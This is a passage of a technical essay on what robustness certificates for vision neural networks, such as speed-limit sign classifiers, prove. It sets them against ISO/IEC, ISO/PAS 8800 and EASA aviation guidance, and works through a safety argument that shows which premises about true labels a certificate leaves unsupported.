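*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera with a generative model, which produces images from a state and an input representing conditions such as lighting and weather. Every image generated from a 30 sign would have the label "30". A region is then a range of states and conditions, not a range of pixel values around a photograph.

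A region of generated images is more natural for a traffic sign, because it can include heavy fog without including every small change to the pixels. It relies on two premises: that real photographs resemble the generated images closely enough, and that each generated image shows the sign it was meant to show. People can at least test the second premise by looking at the images. If they inspected 3,000 random images generated from signs that read 30, and the sign read 30 in all of them, they could be 95% confident that it reads otherwise in fewer than about 0.1% of such images.

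## What safety standards take robustness certificates to show

Before a certified network goes into a car or an aircraft, its maker must convince safety assessors, who work from published standards and official guidance. These documents mostly treat stable outputs and correct outputs as separate matters. The document that covers certificates in the most detail also mentions the condition that connects the two, but does not formally require it.

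### An international standard on formal methods

In 2023, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the voluntary standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. It sets out how developers should use formal methods (mathematical proof techniques) to assess robustness.

The standard defines stability as the extent to which a network's output remains the same when its inputs change. For a classifier, a stability criterion, like a certificate, determines whether the decision stays the same for every input in a chosen set. The developer must specify at least the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the expected stability property. This minimum list does not include the correct output for each input. A draft of a later part of the ISO/IEC series similarly defines stability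 as "invariant output under specified perturbations on input".

However, ISO/IEC (2023) adds that a stability criterion relies on information about the expected output, which the developer may already have or may get from a simulation. The criterion suits domains "where the expected answer is known to be similar". This is nearly the requirement that the true class be constant, but "similar" is too weak for a classifier. Speed limits of 30 and 50 are similar answers, but only one can be right. The standard also recommends stability criteria for any decision-making process, including classification. That recommendation is too broad, because the expected answer in a classification task is constant in some regions and changes in others.

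One example in the standard meets both conditions for a robustness proof to establish correctness. The original image is "correctly classified as a car", and it still shows a car when rotated by up to 5 degrees. A proof that the network still outputs "car" under these rotations therefore also proves that the output is correct. The example in the introduction does not require the original classification to be correct. The network outputs "car" for an image that could show a lorry, and the question is whether changing one pixel would change that output.

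National standards bodies voted in 2022 on a draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022). Some of its wording changed before publication:

| Subject | Draft of 2022 | Published text of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What a stability check shows | whether performance "will hold too" | whether performance "can hold too" |
| Where developers should use a stability property | only where the expected behaviour is regular | where the expected behaviour is regular |
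| What ordinary changes in the environment should not affect | the network's output | the network's robustness |
| How a sensitive network treats informative changes | it responds to them | it is less likely to change its output |

The first change makes the text more accurate, because stability allows good performance to continue but does not guarantee it. The third removes the draft's useful statement that a change of lighting should not alter the output, which is an assumption about the right answer. The fourth looks like a mistake, since the standard defines sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies.

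The contrast between stability and sensitivity is useful because a network that reads speed limit signs should ignore noise but change its answer when a 30 becomes an 80. But to decide which changes are noise, a developer has to know whether the true class changes, and measuring the network's outputs cannot show that.

### Cars and aircraft

ISO's specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour that results from "output insufficiencies", systematic errors or hardware errors, according to its abstract. An output insufficiency is, roughly, an output that is not good enough for safety even though nothing has broken. For example, a network that reads every image near a photograph of an 80 speed-limit sign as 30 is stable, but its output would be insufficient in this sense.

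According to the same abstract, ISO describes properties of AI systems that can support a safety claim but does not go into particular methods such as deep neural networks. A manufacturer therefore has to work out what a certificate contributes to the claim. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, applies the framework to an object detector and treats verification of the AI component as one part of the work.

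European aviation guidance separates stability from correct behaviour more clearly. In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published ForMuLA, a report on formal methods. According to EASA's summary, these methods can help assess a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. A certificate is evidence for stability, but assessing compliance with intended behaviour also requires a statement of what the network should do. EASA describes another research project as having separate lines of work on representative data, generalisation and robustness.

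The guidance is still changing. EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024, and EASA (2026) invited comments on a proposed Issue 3 until 12 August 2026. The proposed issue covers more AI techniques and operations with no person present. EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI opened for consultation in November 2025, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025).

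SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, are also preparing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) from August 2025 gave June 2026 as the target publication date. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with the date 31 December 2026.

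*Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024), an Airbus presentation, placed proofs of local stability under the robustness part of the planned standard. EASA's summary lists stability and robustness separately, so an assessor may find the same kind of certificate under either heading.

### A safety argument for one traffic sign

Suppose a test photograph shows a speed-limit sign in good light. With black at 0 and white at 1, the digits are 0.1 or darker, and the plate behind them is 0.9 or lighter. A certificate proves that the network's prediction is the same for every image whose pixels all lie within 0.05 of the photograph's. A safety engineer offers this certificate as evidence for the claim "the sign is classified correctly throughout this region". Written out in full, the argument is:

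1. The network gives the same class to every image in the region.
2. The network classifies the photograph as "30", and the recorded label is also "30".
3. The recorded label is true.
4. Every image in the region that has a true class belongs to the class "30".
5. Therefore, the network classifies every image in the region that has a true class correctly.

The certificate establishes line 1, and running the network once on the photograph establishes line 2. Lines 3 and 4 are the missing premises. Given lines 1 and 2, the if-and-only-if statement implies that the claim is true exactly when lines 3 and 4 are both true, so an assessor who doubts either premise must also doubt the claim.

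Different people would have the knowledge to support each line. A manufacturer might divide the responsibility like this:

| Line | Evidence | Who could sign for it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant prediction | The certificate, for the network as installed | The verification engineer |
| True label at the centre | The road authority's record of the sign, or agreement among several people who label the photograph independently | The person responsible for the dataset |
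| Constant true class | A rule for reading signs that covers the whole region, and trials with people that support the rule | The engineer who specifies the permitted changes, with a specialist in human vision |

An audit of labels can support line 3, but it provides no evidence about line 4. Checking the photograph repeatedly doesn't either, because line 4 is about all the other images in the region.

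For this photograph, the engineer can make a good case for line 4. A digit pixel can become no lighter than 0.15, and a plate pixel no darker than 0.85. The digits therefore stay at least 0.70 darker than the plate, and no gap in the 3 can close to form an 8. If trials show that people always read this pattern as 30 when the contrast is at least 0.70, the true class is constant across the region. Real photographs also have intermediate pixels along the edges of the digits, so people must still read the pattern as 30 for every value those pixels can take.

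A contrast of D can fall to D − 2r when each pixel may change by r. For the foggy sign described earlier, D is 0.06 and r is 0.05, so the contrast can fall to −0.04. A gap could then become darker than the digit around it, and the argument fails. The two certificates may look the same to an assessor, but only the one for the clear photograph comes with a plausible argument for line 4.

The engineer must also state what "correct" means. If the right answer is the number on the sign beside the road, regardless of what people read in the image, line 4 becomes the premise that only a 30 sign could have produced an image in this region. To support that premise, the engineer would need camera tests in fog, rain and glare, and a list of the signs the car may meet, because trials with readers would not be enough.

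Even the completed argument covers only one region. ISO/IEC notes that a local guarantee does not extend to other samples in the dataset. A car's camera will produce new images, many of them outside the regions around the test photographs. If the manufacturer certifies regions around these new images as they arrive, nobody will have labelled the images, so line 3 is unsupported.

### Assurance studies that use proofs of stability

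The closest published examples are demonstrations and research studies, which have a narrower purpose than a complete product safety case. In the ForMuLA report, EASA and Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing in an aircraft, for use by maintenance staff on the ground. EASA's summary lists checks on data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but it does not state an assumption about how the true answer varies within a region.

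For an estimate like this, the counterpart of line 4 is a limit on how much the true remaining life can vary. Suppose the network's estimate varies by at most 5 hours over a region, but the true remaining life ranges from 300 to 500 hours. The network must then be wrong by at least (200 − 5)/2 = 97.5 hours somewhere in the region. If the estimate varied less, this minimum error would be slightly larger.

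Ducoffe gives the property to prove as a formula. For a given input X, the engineer sets a lower limit l(X) and an upper limit u(X) on each output. The property holds if, for every input Z in the region around X,

max(f(Z) − u(X), l(X) − f(Z)) ≤ 0.

If the limits are 480 and 520 hours, an estimate of 510 gives max(−10, −30) = −10 and passes, while an estimate of 530 gives 10 and fails. The limits depend on X and stay the same for every Z. Passing therefore shows that the estimate at Z is acceptable only if estimates between 480 and 520 hours are also acceptable for the bearing that Z describes.

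Ducoffe applies this to surrogate models, which are networks that replace slow engineering calculations. The engineer can run the original calculation at other points in the region to test the limits. Ducoffe also requires monotonicity, meaning that the output must never move in the wrong direction when certain inputs increase. For a bearing, more wear should not increase the estimated life. A network that always answers "500 hours" satisfies that rule and is perfectly stable, so proving both monotonicity and stability does not show that a network's estimates are right.

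The regulator's objective may concern only stability. According to EASA's announcement, the ForMuLA report addressed EASA objectives on the stability of learning algorithms and trained models. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) cite EASA's guidance and ForMuLA as reasons to use formal methods as a means of compliance. A certificate is direct evidence for a stability objective, and premises about the true class become necessary only when someone uses the certificate to support a claim of correctness.

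*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* is more explicit about its assumption that inputs close enough together have the same true class, so an assessor can see the assumption and challenge it.

Aviation researchers also have a framework, called "Overarching Properties", that can include the missing premises. In a study sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues apply it to a system that helps aircraft align with a runway. The framework requires developers to show intent (the written requirements capture what people want from the system), correctness (the system meets those requirements) and innocuity (anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm).

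For the traffic sign, the written requirement would be "answer 30 throughout this region". The certificate and the prediction at the centre together show that the network meets this requirement, which counts as correctness in this framework. Lines 3 and 4 belong under intent because they justify the requirement. An assessor should therefore check whether "correct" in a safety case means agreement with a written requirement or with the truth.

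### Certificates beside test accuracy

Engineers who use certificates can reply that they never meant a certificate to be the whole safety case. Testing shows how often the network is right on a sample of images, and the certificate shows that small changes can't alter its answer. The ISO/IEC standard similarly treats robustness as one part of reliability and describes formal methods as complementary to other methods, such as statistical analysis.

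If a network gives different answers for two images with the same true class, at least one answer is wrong. A certificate rules out every error caused by a change of prediction within its region, which no practical number of tests could do. If the only permitted changes are camera noise and "correct" means the class of the original scene, a certificate and a correct prediction at the centre are enough to show that the network's predictions are correct throughout the region.

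In other cases, high test accuracy and robustness certificates together do not show that predictions are correct throughout the certified regions. High test accuracy is evidence that predictions for the test images at the centres of these regions tend to be right, provided the recorded labels are mostly true. The certificates show that those predictions stay the same in the surrounding regions, but neither result is evidence that the true class does too. Adding more test images and certificates provides more labelled centres, but the images around them still have no labels.

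Sensitivity tests can partly address this weakness. An engineer could photograph a 30 sign and an 80 sign on the same post, in the same light, and check that the network changes its answer. The engineer could also make the signs harder to read in small steps and ask people to label each photograph, to find roughly where the true class becomes unclear. These tests cover only the photographs taken, but they might reveal a certified region that is too large.

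Without such evidence, the engineer can still defend the narrower claim that the network classifies the photograph as 30, matching its recorded label, and that no change of up to 0.05 per pixel alters that classification.
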